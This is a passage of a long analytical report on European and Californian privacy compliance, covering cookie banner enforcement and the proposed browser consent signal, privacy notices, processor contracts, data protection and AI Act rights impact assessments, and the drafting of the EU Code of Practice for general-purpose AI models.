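Unlike Google and Facebook, most website owners could not afford teams of lawyers to tell them what the CNIL expected, so published guidance might matter more to them. Dimova and colleagues compared countries to see whether compliance was higher where the regulator had published guidance on cookie banners, and where it had handled more cookie cases.

Guidance and the number of cases were both associated with higher compliance. The correlations were 0.62 for guidance and 0.42 for cases, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Guidance could statistically account for about 38% of the differences in compliance between countries, and cases for about 18% (the squares of the correlations). These shares cannot be added, because regulators that bring cases often also publish guidance.

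| Country | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None listed | 2020 |
| Austria | 44% | 19 | None listed | 2023 |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37.0 million | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 43% | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645.3 million | 2020 |
| Netherlands | 26% | 14 | €1.2 million | 2019 |
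| Greece | 21% | 4 | €0.4 million | 2020 |
| Bulgaria | 14% | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Individual countries fit the pattern only loosely. Denmark had no fines on the list but did best. Slovakia had no guidance or cases but still overtook France, perhaps because its websites copied changes that began elsewhere. Greece published guidance in 2020 but remained near the bottom.

None of this proves that guidance causes compliance. Countries where people care more about privacy may have both busier regulators and more careful website owners. The test also recorded only whether a country had published guidance at some point, not when. Austria's average compliance over the six years was the third highest, but its regulator did not publish guidance until 2023, so the guidance can't explain most of that record.

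The French results also suggest that guidance alone is not enough. The CNIL published a recommendation on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until the end of March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues saw no jump after either date like the one that followed the fines. Many site owners may have learned from the recommendation what to build, but waited to see whether anyone would enforce it. This could also explain why countries with guidance did better overall, if guidance makes later enforcement easier to follow.

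### Complaints in bulk

Websites faced pressure from campaigners as well as regulators. In May 2021 noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, used software to find unlawful banners and draft a complaint about each one, starting with more than 500 sites that used OneTrust. It sent each company the draft complaint with instructions for changing the settings, and gave it a month to make the changes before going to any authority.

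Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed their problems by August. That seems too high, because noyb's 42% was the share of violations that companies had corrected. noyb then filed 422 formal complaints, so fewer than one site in five can have fixed everything. Many owners had removed the most obvious faults, such as pre-ticked boxes, and left others in place.

noyb filed another 226 complaints in 2022. Among sites in the archive study that used OneTrust, the share with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. The French fines fell in the middle of that period, so it isn't possible to say how much of the rise was due to noyb.

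Standardisation helped noyb's campaign. Sites that used the same platform tended to have the same faults, where software could find them, and hundreds of owners could use one set of instructions to fix them. noyb could also check banners from its office in Vienna because they are public, which it could not have done with 500 companies' internal risk assessments.

### The vendors' part

If a few companies supply banners to a large part of the web, changing their software ought to be the quickest way to improve compliance. In the archive study, the share of websites using a consent platform rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024. By then OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google Funding Choices together had about 62% of that market, although Google's share may include sites that used its product only to deal with ad blockers.

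Compliance rose at about the same time on sites that used these vendors' platforms and sites that had built their own banners, and no major platform came close to having a reject button on every site. Dimova and colleagues had expected the vendors to respond to the French fines by changing their default settings or dropping support for unlawful designs. In that case, sites using a platform should have improved faster than the others, and a vendor's new customers should have had almost uniformly good banners, but neither happened.

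This is why the researchers credit website owners with most of the improvement. The evidence supports this explanation for the timing of the improvement, but a vendor may still affect how good a site's banner is. In 2024, 49% of sites using OneTrust had a reject option, compared with 27% of sites without a platform. The data can't show whether careful owners choose OneTrust or OneTrust makes owners more careful.

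Vendors of consent banners have an incentive to raise acceptance rates. Some advertise "consent optimization" and let customers test several designs to see which gets the most acceptances. Regulators have mostly fined the sites, so the vendors' customers carry the legal risk.

### Where regulators disagreed

Website owners could fairly object that regulators did not all want the same banner. noyb's complaints had reached authorities in many countries at once, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a taskforce to coordinate the response.

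The taskforce reported in January 2023 that most authorities thought a banner with an accept button but no way to refuse on the same layer broke the law. A few disagreed because Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive does not mention a reject option. The taskforce rejected pre-ticked boxes but declined to set a general standard for colours and contrast, which it said authorities had to judge case by case.

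Italy had already set a different rule. The Italian authority's 2021 guidelines required a cross in the corner of the banner, which closed it and left all non-essential cookies off, so a visitor could refuse in one click without seeing the word "reject". The same guidelines, as quoted by Dimova and colleagues, said that a visitor's first action on a site must be aimed at giving consent and "may never consist in refusing such consent". Read without the cross requirement, that statement looks like the opposite of the French rule.

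The French and Italian rules protect people in much the same way, but a company with customers in both countries had to work out whether one banner would satisfy both. Software that measures compliance by searching for reject buttons could also record a banner as a failure even though it follows the Italian guidelines.

### A signal in place of the banner

By 2025 the European Commission had concluded that better banners were not enough. In the Digital Omnibus it proposed a new Article 88b of the GDPR, which would have let people set their preferences in a browser or similar software. The software would have sent those preferences to websites automatically, and websites would have had to follow them.

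According to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*, websites would have had to accept the cookie signals 24 months after the law took effect, and browser makers, except smaller companies, would have had 48 months to build them in. News media would have been exempt because the Commission did not want to endanger the advertising income that pays for journalism.

Europe had tried something like this before, and the technology existed, but websites had no duty to obey it. Dachwitz (2026) recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that several browsers added a "Do Not Track" setting more than fifteen years ago, and the advertising industry ignored it. The European Parliament tried to make such a signal binding in the late 2010s but failed against heavy opposition from industry. Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage people's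 consent choices, but let websites ignore those choices. Only one such service had obtained official certification by June 2026.

Article 88b would have imposed that duty. Website operators have a financial interest in getting consent, and they design their banners accordingly. The Commission's plan would also have shifted much of that design work to browser makers and standards bodies.

### The argument over Article 88b

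In September 2026 a coalition of 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and academics asked EU legislators to keep the article. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026) argues that banners are the tracking industry's choice and that automated signals would save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year. It adds that browsers already send websites a person's language preference, so sending a tracking preference too would be a small step.

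noyb also contends that banners give a false picture of what people want. It puts acceptance rates at up to 90% where sites use dark patterns, and the share of people who actually want tracking at 3% to 10%, PPC Land reports. The European Data Protection Board supported the signal as well, although it opposed other parts of the package.

The opponents' case is mainly about money. In a study commissioned by Google, Implement Consulting Group estimated that consent rates would fall by 60% to 65% if people could decide once in their browser. Businesses would then lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in sales from advertising, because adverts would be less well targeted and their results harder to measure. The estimate is based on Apple's App Tracking Transparency, which makes iPhone apps ask permission before tracking. After Apple introduced it, the trackable share of traffic fell by about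 45 percentage points across seven EU markets.

Google also objected to the article in its own paper, arguing that choices made in a browser would bind every website a person visits in the European Economic Area. It warned of technical and legal complications with a "potentially catastrophic effect" on the user experience.

noyb replied that the Commission had never proposed a single switch for all advertising. People would still have been able to consent to particular sites and purposes. But the coalition also promises that people could set their preferences once and very rarely see another banner. To deliver both, browsers would need a general setting with exceptions for chosen sites, and a great deal would depend on how many people bothered to make exceptions. If few did, the drop in consent could be close to what Google fears.

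A general "yes" would also be harder to defend in law than a general "no". The GDPR requires consent, but not refusal, to be specific and informed, and someone who ticks "accept tracking everywhere" knows little about the thousands of companies involved. A lawful signal would therefore tend to work better for refusing tracking than for accepting it, which helps explain why advertisers fought it so hard.

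The estimate of €40 billion to €50 billion calls for some caution, because an interested company paid for the study and the figure counts sales lost by advertisers, some of which might go to competitors. Apple's prompt is also an imperfect comparison. Even so, the study's central assumption is awkward for the opponents. If consent would fall by more than half once people could refuse easily, much of the consent websites now collect depends on how they ask.

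Smaller publishers have a better argument. Google and Apple make the most widely used browsers, so a rule that moves consent into the browser gives them power over other firms' income. The exemption for news media would have protected some publishers, but it would also have left banners on many of the most visited sites.

### California's opt-out signal

California's privacy law lets a business sell or share personal data for advertising until the person objects. Businesses there already have to treat Global Privacy Control, a short message that a browser sends with each page request, as an objection. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states also recognise it. IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU* calls the signal a success story and reports that at least 385,000 websites have implemented it.

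The state has enforced the rule mainly through settlements. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million after the attorney general accused it of selling customers' data without telling them and ignoring the signal. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in a case about adverts that kept tracking people who had opted out. The retailer Tractor Supply paid California's privacy agency $1.35 million the same year after the agency found, among other things, that the company's website did not respond to the signal.

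Two smaller cases concerned the design and upkeep of consent tools. Honda paid $632,500, partly because its cookie tool took two steps to refuse and one to accept. The CNIL found much the same fault at Google. The clothing company Todd Snyder paid $345,178 after its website's opt-out tool failed for 40 days. The company had relied on a vendor to run the tool, but the agency did not accept that as an excuse.

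These five settlements total about $5 million, a small fraction of what France fined Google in one decision and a minor cost for a large advertiser. But the violations were easy to prove, because an investigator can switch on the signal, load a page and see which companies receive data, without arguing about the colour of a button or whether a visitor understood the text.

California's signal also depends on people having a browser that can send it, and the most popular browsers have been slow to add that option. A state law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to include a setting for sending it from January 2027. The count of 385,000 websites shows how widely businesses have adopted the signal, but it is weak evidence of how much tracking the signal has stopped until many more people use it.

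Europe could not simply copy Global Privacy Control, because the signal only lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data. Article 5(3) requires consent before a site stores anything non-essential on a device, whether or not it later sells the data. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, cites a May 2026 study that found the American signal could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them without a change in the law. The coalition points to a European design, Advanced Data Protection Control, that would also let people consent to particular companies and purposes.

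### What the Council agreed

The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, removed Article 88b from its draft on 18 June 2026. Germany, France and Poland had pushed for this, according to noyb. In its September letter, the coalition asked the Irish presidency to put the article back, without success.

Ambassadors failed to agree on the wider package on 7 October but approved a negotiating mandate two weeks later. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. The mandate drops the Commission's plan to move the cookie rule into the GDPR.

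| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the cookie rule | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive |
| Binding browser signal | Yes, except for news media | No |
| Refusal | One click | One click |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Start of the revised cookie rule | Six months after publication | Up to 24 months for national laws |

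The mandate would still remove some banners. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) lists six purposes that would need no consent. Three are sending a message over a network, providing a service the user has asked for, and keeping the service or device secure. The others are a site's own anonymous visitor statistics, audience measurement for media companies, and measuring adverts that match the page rather than the person. A small company that only counts its visitors could therefore drop its banner, while one that follows people across websites would still need consent.

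The one-click rule would settle most of the disagreement among regulators about reject buttons. The GDPR requires a consent request to be clear and in plain language but does not limit how many clicks a refusal may take, so vendors, website owners and regulators have had to work that out themselves. In one sense the rule would complete the process Edelman described, because it would write industry's banner into law. But the Council's version of the banner is much closer to the purpose of Article 5(3) than the one industry built, because refusing would be as quick as accepting.

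Keeping the rule in a directive means each country will have to write it into national law again, which is how Europe ended up with different cookie notices. But national regulators could probably go on acting alone against companies based elsewhere, as the CNIL did. The Commission's version might have sent many of those cases to Ireland.

Nothing is final until the European Parliament agrees. Parliament's two lead negotiators were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wanted a "real deregulation agenda". They had more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

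Parliament has not yet decided whether to support the signal and expects to settle its position in February 2027. Talks with the Council cannot start until it has a position, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). If Parliament supports the signal, it will have to persuade the Council, which has already rejected the idea. If the two reached a deal on the Council's terms and it took effect at the end of 2027, member states would have until the end of 2029 to require a one-click refusal, eight years after the CNIL fined Google for not offering one.

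## Privacy notices, impact assessments and other GDPR paperwork

Besides highly visible cookie banners, the GDPR has produced a great deal of paperwork that users seldom read or never see. Three GDPR duties have each led to a standard document.

| Duty | What the firm must do | Purpose | Usual document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Articles 12 to 14) | Tell people who uses their data, why, for how long and what rights they have | Let people understand what happens to their data and object | Privacy notice |
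| Processor contract (Article 28) | Sign a binding contract with any supplier that handles data on its behalf | Keep the protection in place when data changes hands | The supplier's standard agreement |
| Data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | Assess the risks before any project likely to put people's rights at high risk | Find and reduce harm before it happens | A template or software questionnaire |

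Privacy notices are public, so researchers have measured thousands of them. Contracts and impact assessments usually stay inside companies, and most of the evidence about them comes from interviews and a few disputes.

### Privacy notices before and after May 2018

Article 12 requires firms to inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Articles 13 and 14 list about a dozen things to tell them, including why the firm is processing their data, who will receive it and how to complain. A notice that covers all of this is hard to keep concise.

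*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) compared 6,278 English-language notices from before and after the GDPR took effect. Roughly half came from popular sites in EU countries and the rest from sites around the world. The average word count rose by 35% in the EU notices and by 25% in the global sample.

Some of the extra length was useful. Software that sorted the text by topic showed that coverage of how long firms keep data improved by 52% in the EU sample, and coverage of people's access to their data by 21%. About 25% of EU notices became more specific about what the firm did with data, but about 23% became less specific, as some firms covered more practices by describing them more vaguely.

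Linden and colleagues also showed screenshots of privacy notices to 470 people. The share of ratings that called EU notices attractive rose from 47.7% to 51.1%. But the researchers asked participants not to read the text, so the result doesn't show whether anyone understood the notices better.

Privacy notices had been getting longer for years before the GDPR. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) found that the median length rose 74%, from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019, with the sharpest growth after the GDPR. The median notice also became harder to read. It required 11.9 years of American schooling in 2000, roughly the end of high school, and 13.2 in 2019, roughly the first year of college. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) found that its 2018 notices, mostly from popular sites, averaged 3,200 words. They scored 32 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where 100 is very easy. Readability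 formulas like these only count features such as word and sentence length, so they are a rough guide to how well people understand a text.

Few people read notices this long. Waldman cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website they visit would take the average person 244 hours a year. He also cites a survey in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information with anyone. This suggests that the mere existence of a notice can mislead people about what it contains, although the survey was not about GDPR notices.

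### Copied notices

Researchers often look for copied wording with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two texts share by the number of distinct items across both. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) collected 112,041 copies of privacy policies and used this index to compare them sentence by sentence. Two notices of 100 sentences each would score just above 0.7 if they shared 83 sentences.

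*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites an analysis concluding that scores above 0.7 probably come from notices that are identical except for the organisation's name. The paper suggests that templates spread the layout of notices as well as their wording, but describes the evidence for this as circumstantial.

Copying can also improve notices. Switzerland revised its privacy law in September 2023 to bring it closer to the GDPR. Swiss law gives people similar rights but, unlike the GDPR, does not require notices to mention all of them. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino, 2025) examined more than 35,000 Swiss and EU websites a week before the change and a month after. On sites aimed only at Switzerland, the share of notices that mentioned each right rose by about 2 to 7 percentage points, while notices on EU sites hardly changed.

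At least 18% of these local Swiss sites used a policy generator, software that writes a notice from the owner's answers. The most popular generators are free or cost about $100 a year. Generated notices had disclosure rates up to 15 percentage points higher than other notices. This supports the case for standard forms, especially for small businesses.

However, owners who use a generator may simply be more careful than those who don't. Nenadic and colleagues checked only whether a notice mentioned a right, not whether the business respected it. A generator also depends on what the owner types in, so if the owner forgets about an advertising tracker, the notice will be wrong even though it has all the right headings.

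### The supplier's contract

A company that uses a payroll service or cloud storage hands personal data to a supplier, which the GDPR calls a processor. Under Article 28, their contract must allow the supplier to process the data only on the customer's documented instructions. It must also require security and confidentiality, control the use of subcontractors, allow audits, and make the supplier delete or return the data when the service ends.

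The article is written as if the customer were in charge. In practice, a dentist who signs up for a large cloud service accepts its standard agreement, including the "instructions" the dentist is supposedly giving. The dentist may have a right to audit the supplier but is very unlikely to use it.

The European Data Protection Board has said in guidance that these contracts should not merely repeat the GDPR, and that a small customer's weak bargaining position does not excuse unlawful terms. In 2021 the Commission published model clauses for such contracts, which gave firms an official text to copy. Different firms can use the same legal terms, but the parties to each contract must describe their actual data, purposes and security measures in annexes.

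Even large customers can sign contracts that are too vague. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the European Commission's contract for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect or why. The case fell under a law for EU institutions that parallels the GDPR. The supervisor closed it in July 2025, after the Commission changed its arrangements.

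### Impact assessments inside companies

A data protection impact assessment must describe the project, explain why the use of data is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk would remain, the firm must consult the data protection authority before starting the project. Otherwise the firm doesn't have to send the assessment to anyone, and it never has to publish it.

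Waldman's interviews suggest how these assessments can go wrong. On the blog TeachPrivacy, he describes a company whose engineers had instructions to "just check 'no'" in every box to indicate that their work posed no privacy risks. The privacy staff and lawyers who wrote the form told him they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy. The form therefore recorded projects as safe whether or not anyone had examined them.

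Other engineers treated privacy review as a formality or as someone else's work. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Some of the engineers and designers in IAPP's *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground* agreed that privacy was important but said other people handled it. Waldman found that eleven of thirteen compliance staff agreed with an executive who said "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

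Waldman (2022), in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, argues that people who regularly complete impact assessments come to think privacy law consists of filling out documents. Legislators can pick up the same idea. He found that many American privacy bills would require the kinds of assessments, training and record-keeping that companies already had.

These interviews do not show how common the problem is, because the samples were small and the companies were mostly American. The interviews from before May 2018 also describe companies' existing habits rather than their response to Article 35.

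### Who designs the compliance software

Many companies buy software to manage this work. In ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection*, Waldman reports that an industry directory listed 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later. He found that many had designed their products without privacy lawyers or other privacy professionals. One had thirteen employees, none of them lawyers, and advertised that its product "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation".

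Almost 72% of vendors at some point presented their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, although most products covered no more than two or three of its requirements. Vendors concentrated on the parts of the law that engineers could turn into code. Software can find personal data in a company's files, keep a log or remind someone to complete a form. It is much harder to write a program that decides whether a project should collect the data at all, which is the question of necessity and proportionality in Article 35.

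Waldman accepts that vendors can help companies, especially start-ups, do things they could not do alone. He objects to tools that build in a particular reading of the law. Customers can't see how the engineers interpreted it, and small firms lack the staff to check.

### Assessments that made a difference

Because firms rarely publish their impact assessments, researchers can't count good and bad ones as they did with cookie banners. The best-known examples come from courts and public bodies, so they may not be typical.

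South Wales Police wrote an impact assessment for its use of live facial recognition, under a British rule for police that closely resembles Article 35. In 2019 a court accepted the assessment and warned judges against second-guessing a conscientious one. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020, holding that the assessment wrongly assumed the force's use of the technology respected the right to privacy, and so did not deal properly with the risks. The first ruling fits Edelman's prediction that courts will defer to an organisation's own procedures, but the appeal judges examined the document's content.

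A poor assessment can also stop a project. In July 2022 Denmark's data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's Chromebooks and Workspace in its schools, largely because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils. The authority suspended the ban two months later to give the municipality time to fix the problems.

The strongest case for impact assessments comes from the Netherlands. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice and Security published an assessment of Microsoft Office by the consultancy Privacy Company. It found that Microsoft was collecting data on a large scale about how individual employees used programs such as Word and Outlook, without properly documenting this. Microsoft then changed the software and agreed to stricter contract terms with the Dutch government. A follow-up in 2019 found that the changes had addressed the main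 risks in the desktop version, but the ministry still advised against using the web and mobile versions. Later that year Microsoft offered similar contract terms to its business customers worldwide.

In this case an impact assessment improved both a product and the supplier's standard contract. But the ministry had advantages that most customers lack. It paid outside experts to examine the data the software sent, published their findings and negotiated for about 300,000 government workstations. A company that fills in a questionnaire about its own product has no outside check and much less reason to look for problems.

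### The AI Act's version

The AI Act requires a similar document, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, certain organisations must complete one before they first use a high-risk AI system. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty applies from 2 December 2027.

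The company that builds a system can test it in general, but the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") knows more about where and on whom it will be used. A scoring system that works well for most applicants at one bank might work badly at another for the migrant workers who are many of its customers. The assessment is meant to find such problems. It covers all fundamental rights, including equality and access to social benefits, whereas GDPR assessments start from the use of personal data.

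The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27(1) of the AI Act, and deployers will have to use it once it is final. The Commission will also turn it into an automated tool on its AI Act website to make it easier to fill in.

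Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to express interest by 4 December in trying the template on one of their own systems. Here a regulator is choosing the form and testing it a year before the duty applies, whereas banners and privacy notices spread before regulators had settled what they should contain.

### Comparing the two assessments

The main differences are visible in the two laws.

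| Subject | GDPR, Article 35 | AI Act, Article 27 | Room for copied answers in the AI Act version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity | Description of the data use and its purposes | Description of the deployer's own processes that will use the system | Low |
| Time and frequency | No separate item | How long and how often the deployer will use the system | Low |
| Necessity and proportionality | Required | No separate item | None, because the item is missing |
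| People affected | Risks to the people whose data the firm uses | Categories of people and groups affected in the specific context | Moderate |
| Risks | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of the provider's information | High |
| Safeguards | Measures to reduce the risks, including security | Human oversight, following the provider's instructions | High |
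| If something goes wrong | No separate item | Planned response, internal governance and complaints | Moderate |
| Regulator | Firm consults it if a high risk remains | Deployer sends it the completed template | Does not apply |

Suppose a city buys software that ranks applications for public housing. In the impact assessment, it could write under "risks" that the system may produce biased results, and under "oversight" that a trained employee reviews every recommendation. The supplier could give the same two sentences to a hundred other cities, and they would be true in almost all of them. It's harder to copy an answer about how many applications the city receives, which officials see the ranking and what happens to applicants without a fixed address.

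The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on its earlier assessments or on the provider's. This is reasonable when the same office buys an updated version of a system. But a provider's assessment could become the standard answer for all its customers, even though the article exists because providers cannot know each customer's circumstances.

The GDPR requires a firm to assess whether it needs to use the data in this way, and the firm may conclude that it doesn't. Article 27 leaves out this question. It mostly requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system and manage the risks, which presumes that the system will go ahead. During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed that deployers should not use a system if they could find no plan to mitigate its risks, but the final text did not include that rule.

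Many deployers will have to complete both assessments, since high-risk systems often use personal data. Under the AI Act, its assessment should then complement the GDPR one. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide, recommends doing them together and cross-referencing them. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan model form, combines the two in 64 pages. It has separate headings for whether the data use is necessary, whether the firm collects too much data and what the people affected think. A deployer using this form would still have to answer the question that Article 27 leaves out.

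The AI Act provides stronger outside checks than the GDPR. Regulators see few GDPR assessments unless they ask for them, but Article 27 of the AI Act requires deployers to submit the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces this part of the Act. An authority that receives hundreds of answers in the same format could search them for copied text, much as researchers did with privacy notices, but this will help only if it has the staff to follow up.

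### Scores and ready-made answers

Other organisations have already produced tools. In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software that rates four risk indicators for each right affected, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

Ratings make assessments easier to compare, but combining them can hide serious harm. A system that barely affects three rights and severely damages a fourth would look fairly safe on average. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), written as advice for EU-funded researchers, tries to avoid this. Its method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

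Some private tools are less accurate. Agent Liability's *Operator Tools* (2026) offers a free generator with seven sections, one for each "mandatory element" of Article 27(1), but the article lists only six. The official template should prevent such mistakes, because deployers will have to use the Commission's list of questions.

Plutat's *fundamental-rights-impact-assessment-eu-ai-act-art-27* offers a downloadable tool that drafts the fundamental rights impact assessment for a particular AI system, including the groups affected and the remaining risks. Such a tool could help a small town hall that has never done an assessment before. But AI can also word the same generic answer differently for every deployer, so a search for copied text would miss it. To find out whether an assessment reflects what happens in practice, an authority would have to compare it with the system in use, for example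 by checking how often staff overrule the system's recommendations.

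## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act sets out its duties for general-purpose models only briefly, but unlike the cookie rule, it also set up a process for working out the details of compliance before the Commission could fine anyone. That process led to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

### What the AI Act requires of model providers

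Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data on an official template. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

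Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

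The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks takes up one sentence, which doesn't specify how to measure a risk, how much risk is too much or what the provider must write down. Article 56 leaves these matters to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps to organise. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

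The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the drafters missed it by ten weeks. If there had been no adequate code by August, the Commission could have written common rules itself, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains in its slides. This gave companies that disliked the drafts some reason to keep taking part in the drafting, because they could decline to sign the code but could not opt out of the Commission's rules.

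### What signing the Code does in law

Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats it as compliant with every duty the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

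If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the AI Act requires the Commission to start by presuming that the provider has complied. Following the Code is evidence in the provider's favour, but the Commission can decide that it isn't enough. This could happen if a provider carries out every measure in the Code and its model still turns out to make serious cyberattacks much easier. A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code, meanwhile, has not necessarily broken the Act.

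In practice the difference may be smaller. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that choose another route. The Commission's *General FAQ* also lists "increased trust" as a benefit. The Commission has said that its checks on signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, and Article 101 requires it to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A lawyer advising a large AI company could reasonably treat this as close to a presumption.

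Recital 117 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*) describes codes as a "central tool" for compliance. It also lets the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission and the AI Board have taken a more modest step by publishing a finding that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool.

### Who wrote it

The Commission appointed independent experts, 13 according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), to chair four working groups. More than a thousand participants took part, including AI companies, publishers, academics and campaign groups. The chairs issued drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to comment on the third, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

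Unlike the managers and in-house lawyers in Edelman's account, the chairs did not work for the companies that would have to follow the rules. But those companies had more access to the chairs than most participants did. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying in Brussels, complained that other groups could not join the workshops that model providers attended with the chairs. There was a practical case for this access, since only the providers knew how they tested their models, and they could choose not to sign the code.

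### Three duties that changed between drafts

The first change concerned which risks a provider has to assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but by the third draft it was on a list of risks that providers could choose to consider. The chairs followed the Act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination is hard to fit into that definition because an old and fairly weak model can also discriminate against job applicants. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, objected that legislators had meant to cover fundamental rights and democracy, and that a voluntary code should not narrow the law.

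The final Code partly reversed this change. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider five broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide whether its model poses any systemic risks of those types. A provider can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can still conclude that the risk does not meet the definition of systemic risk.

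The final Code protects whistleblowers less than the third draft did. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks. The final version only mentions non-retaliation as the last of seven examples of what might indicate a "healthy risk culture". One argument for the change is that EU law already protects whistleblowers, and the Code's recitals refer to that law. But in a statement above the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that current legal protections were limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

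The third change was in the copyright chapter. The March draft required a provider that obtained data from someone else to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector had followed websites' instructions not to crawl them. The final version dropped this requirement. Publishers and other rights holders had wanted the requirement because a company could otherwise avoid the rules on web crawling by getting its data from a firm that had ignored them. AI companies generally argued that the copyright measures went further than the Act.

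Rights holders said the final Code failed to protect their work, but the AI lawyer Heidrich (2025), in *The EU’s AI Act pushes transparency but could overwhelm developers with paperwork*, called its copyright chapter a one-sided win for them. One reason he gave is that the chapter requires safeguards against models reproducing protected text, and he thinks it may be impossible to guarantee that models won't do this.

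### From one sentence in Article 55 to a Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter expands Article 55 into ten commitments. A provider worried about cyberattacks, for example, would go through the following steps.

1. **Framework.** The provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general policy for managing severe risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
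2. **Scenarios.** It describes how the harm could happen. One scenario might be a criminal group using the model to find weaknesses in hospital networks.
3. **Tests.** It measures how well the model can do this, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. The testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would to get the best out of the model.
4. **Tiers.** It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached.
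5. **Decision.** It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or keep the model off the market.
6. **Model Report.** It explains all this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model.

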